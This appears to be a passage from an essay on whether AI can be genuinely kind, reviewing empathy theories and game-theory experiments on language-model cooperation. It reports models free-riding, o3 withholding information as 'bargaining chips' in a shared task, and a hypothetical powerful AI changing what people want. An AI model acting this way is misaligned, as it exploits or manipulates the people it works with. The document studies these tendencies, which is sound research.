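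An agent that cares about others and approves of caring has a reason to protect that care when it reflects and resolves its internal conflicts. Effective altruists seem to have done this. They noticed that people care more about a child in front of them than about one far away, and concluded that they should do more for the distant child. But they started out with human feelings, and training might give an AI kind habits without making it approve of those habits.

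### Whether concern comes free with learning

Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) helps the argument's supporters in a different way. He thinks empathy can appear in a selfish learner even if nothing selected for it.

An animal's brain gets basic rewards and punishments from things such as food and pain. It cannot try every situation to find out how rewarding each one is, so it learns to guess, using what Millidge calls a reward model. The brain also represents "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged" in similar ways, because storing them as two unrelated ideas would take more space and require more experience to learn. A reward model that gives similar values to similar situations will then attach some value to her hug as well, so the animal begins to care about her because of what is, from a selfish point of view, a mistake.

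Millidge infers that empathy should be common among mammals, and he cites experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat. He allows that evolution and learning adjust this empathy, strengthening it towards offspring and suppressing it towards rivals. If he is right, an AI with a learned reward model might also come to care about humans, provided it represented their experiences and its own in similar ways. Training on human writing might help with this, though the lack of a human body might hinder it.

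His theory also predicts that people feel more empathy for those who resemble them. Batson's experiment with Elaine fits this prediction, but his experiment with Kayla does not. The women in the Kayla experiment felt more concern for a small child or a dog than for the fellow student they considered most like themselves.

Steven Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the mistake would not last. A child who loves tofu may expect to like feta because the two look alike, but after one bite she has separate feelings about them. In the same way, a baby who likes being hugged might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but her brain will learn the difference because seeing a hug does not produce the sensation of one.

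Suppose a hug is worth 10 to the baby and, because of the resemblance, she at first values seeing someone else hugged at 4. Each time she sees this, she doesn't get the reward she expected, so her brain lowers its estimate by a fifth. After ten hugs, the value has fallen to about 0.4. Yet adults keep feeling for others, sometimes strongly enough to change their whole lives, so Byrnes concludes that some specific mechanism must maintain empathy.

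A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that the correction might never happen in a very social species. A small child depends on other people, so their happiness often predicts good things for her, and she might learn to value it without any special mechanism. Byrnes answered that people readily abandon other childhood lessons when their circumstances change. As a boy he knew that driving was dangerous and forbidden, but once he was old enough he started driving without hesitation.

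Byrnes accepts that people imagine others' feelings by default, but he denies that this is enough to make anyone care, since a torturer can imagine pain very well. In *Social drives 1* (2025) he attributes caring to an inborn "compassion / spite circuit", whose rewards depend partly on whether a person regards someone as a friend or an enemy. As Byrnes describes it, Millidge's reply to his criticism also seemed to involve an evolved mechanism that prevents the correction. If so, the two disagree less than their titles suggest.

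Byrnes makes the stronger argument about a learner whose only rewards come from its own body. But a language model's rewards come from outside it, and if people reward it whenever it helps someone, nothing trains that helpfulness away. Human feedback could therefore serve as the specific mechanism that Byrnes calls for, though people can reward only the behavior they see.

### Kindness and its imitations

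A drive that produces kind behaviour in training may be aimed at something that only overlaps with kindness. Suppose an AI wants people to get what they want. While it can do little more than answer questions, it will behave much like a kind assistant. If it became far more powerful, it could satisfy its drive more easily by changing what people want, for example by making them content with very little. An AI that wanted people to get what they want today might instead harm them by preventing them from ever changing their minds. The critic who raised this problem in a related discussion thought that many different goals lead to the same nice behaviour among agents of similar strength, but far fewer do when one agent is much more powerful than the rest.

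A defender replied that this depends on the agent. If the kindest and wisest person we know became the most powerful being in the world, and power did not corrupt her, she might well stay kind to everyone. Real kindness would also take into account people's wish to keep developing and to sort out their own contradictory desires. The defender did not expect training to produce such kindness automatically, but hoped that developers could find a way to aim for it. It is unclear whether feedback on short conversations can teach it, because the people giving feedback rarely see cases where real and imitated kindness would lead to different actions.

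A model might also behave kindly only because kindness brings rewards, and stop when the rewards end. According to the LessWrong argument, an AI does not need to understand game theory to be kind. But language models have learned from game theory textbooks, and researchers have tested how much they cooperate when they can apply what they learned.

### Cooperation with and without step-by-step reasoning

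Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, while other models answer immediately. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared the two kinds in six games, using models from 2024 and early 2025 and running each model 100 times per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player had 100 points and could keep them or give them to a partner, who would receive double. The table shows the results without reasoning first, then the results with it.

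| Models | Share given away in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek: V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off, on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

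Reasoning was associated with less generosity in every model family, but the size of the difference varied greatly. The OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek comparisons are between separate models, which may differ in ways other than reasoning. The experimenters switched reasoning on and off in a single Claude model, and its cooperation hardly changed.

Li and Shirado made a similar comparison with GPT-4o alone and found a large effect. Its rate of contribution to the public good fell from 96% to 33% when they had it reason in 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also reduced contributions by more than half. So reasoning can greatly reduce cooperation in one model and barely change it in another.

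The steps GPT-4o wrote suggest why. In one trial, it planned to clarify the objective, examine the consequences of each choice, compare them, and then "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The instructions didn't tell it to be selfish. Working out the payoffs shows which choice earns the most points but not whose points matter, and the model gave priority to its own.

The reasoning models also gave up less to punish others. In 98% of trials, GPT-4o gave up points to penalise someone who had taken points from a third player, and o1 did so in 59%. But in the DeepSeek and Claude families, reasoning increased some kinds of punishment.

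In a repeated public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players gained 3,932 points on average over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 players gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 did better than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o then contributed less and less. A reasoner that planned further ahead might have tried to keep its partners contributing.

Li and Shirado named their paper after the 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, and they think the models mirror a human tendency. But later experiments on people found that time to think makes little difference to cooperation on average, so the models fit the original claim better than people do. Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback makes the models' first responses generous, while reasoning methods use a competitive approach taken from earlier programs for games such as poker. The suggestion about feedback is plausible,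 but the one about poker is a guess and does not explain why Claude went on cooperating.

### How the models justified themselves

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested models in a public goods game, with seven copies of the same model playing 15 rounds. In each round every player received 20 tokens, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. Players also chose between two groups, only one of which let members spend tokens to reward or punish each other. The games ran between January and March 2025.

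| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in an earlier experiment with the same design contributed 18.3 tokens. The five reasoning settings at the bottom of the table all contributed less than the ordinary models above them. But the three o3-mini results go against the paper's title, because average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning. The rise is weak evidence too, since the experimenters could afford only one run each of o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview, compared with five of each of the others.

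The players had to explain each decision, and the experimenters used GPT-4o to sort the explanations. Players whose cooperation collapsed appealed to the Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than those who became more cooperative, and were also more likely to say that they could benefit from other players' contributions without making their own. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The cooperative players appealed much more often to the good of the group.

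But the models' explanations for cooperating were sometimes self-interested. Llama 3.3 justified giving all 20 tokens partly by saying that this would raise its own payoff and that generosity might influence how others rewarded or punished it. A person who gave those reasons would count as a strategic cooperator. To enforce cooperation, people had punished each other more often than they rewarded each other, while every model preferred rewards.

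In another experiment, reported in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), players lost nothing by helping each other, yet OpenAI's o3 often wrote about withholding information to gain an advantage. It used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times and called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the task involved no money or market. o3 treated a shared task as a negotiation; it had not correctly worked out that selfishness would benefit it. GPT-4.1 mini seldom wrote this way but still did badly, for the simpler reason that it was not good enough at the task.

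### Results from newer models

Experiments on newer models do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies in 38 games. The models were similarly skilled at coordinating and at reasoning about their opponents, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version 26.5%.

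Cooperation also rose or fell from one generation of models to the next. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. If training gives models something like a drive to cooperate, its strength depends heavily on how each company trains them.

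Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the most cooperative models in Li and Shirado's experiment, where it cooperated in 96% of prisoner's dilemmas, but one of the least cooperative in Affonso's. Li and Shirado's instructions described cooperation as giving points to a partner. Affonso labeled the choices with arbitrary letters and had the players meet for ten rounds. These or other differences between the experiments changed how the model behaved. A person who was kind only when the instructions contained the word "give" would not seem to us to have a kind character.

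The models in Affonso's games knew that the tenth round was the last, so the games also provide the test that separated people's strategic cooperation from other kinds. The newest models behaved in three ways.

- Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and still did so about 57% of the time in the last.
- Gemini 3 Pro opened with cooperation 87% of the time and cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round, but never in the tenth.
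- GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

Gemini 3 Pro's sudden change is what we would expect from explicit calculation. The wording of the Gemini 3 models' written reasoning also changed, from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". Claude's behaviour looks less strategic, and it still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning even at the end. Affonso adds that the Claude models may not have been inclined to apply the argument about last rounds, in which case their cooperation would be little evidence of what they value.

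de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found a similar range among Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Some went on cooperating to the end of a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, and others defected in the last round. The researchers also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating always earns a player more. The newer models cooperated almost every time. Older models without reasoning had not, although a selfish player and a kind one should both cooperate in this game. Some of the older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have reflected a poor grasp of the payoffs, as some people's contributions do in public goods games. The researchers note that the newer models differ from the older ones in their training as well as in their use of reasoning.

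Models can also stop cooperating without any written reasoning. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports on repeated prisoner's dilemmas played with step-by-step reasoning turned off. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one earlier round but 25% when it could see 80, and its behaviour varied greatly between runs. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time, whether it could see no earlier rounds or as many as 80. This consistency looks more like a fixed habit than concern for a partner.

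### What words and internal states can show

To learn why a person was kind, researchers can compare what she did with what she says she felt and how she reasoned, which are partly separate sources of evidence. A language model's behavior, reports of feeling and reasoning may all come from the same human writing. Models have learned from stories in which strangers return wallets, from people's descriptions of pity and guilt, and from textbooks that recommend defection in the prisoner's dilemma. They can reproduce any of these, sometimes together in one answer.

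A model may be continuing a familiar kind of story when it shares its points and writes that it would feel bad otherwise, or completing a familiar exercise when it defects and cites the Nash equilibrium. Li and Shirado tried to reduce this problem by not telling the models that their public goods game would be repeated, because the models might have read about the best way to play it. Written reasoning may also be a justification for a choice the model would have made anyway, as *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* acknowledges. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against treating kind or selfish behaviour in their experiment as evidence of moral reasoning or intentions.

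Responding to emotion is not evidence of having it either. In de Melo and colleagues' experiments, models saw a picture of their opponent's face after each round. Cooperation averaged 55% when the face showed joy at mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the model, and 44% when it showed the reverse. The older models could therefore use a face to judge an opponent's intentions, as a card player can watch for signs of nervousness without feeling nervous himself.

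Researchers can study a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, as well as its words. One method is to record this activity while the model processes stories about guilt, subtract the activity for similar stories without guilt, and add the difference to the model's activity while it plays a dictator game. Millidge proposes a similar approach for empathy, in which researchers would present an AI with test situations to measure how far its learned rewards extend to other people, and edit its internal representations to extend them further.

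If adding the pattern for guilt made a model share more, the pattern would have some of the effects that guilt has in people. We could then call it a functional state, meaning a state identified by its effects on behaviour. This would be better evidence of a mechanism than the model's statement that it felt guilty, because the experimenter would have changed the state and observed the result.

It would not show that the model felt anything. Berridge's experiments on rats suggest that a state can drive behaviour without the feeling that usually accompanies it. The pattern might also represent the guilt of a character the model was writing about. Adding it would then make the model's choices more like that character's, much as a novelist can write a convincing apology without being sorry.
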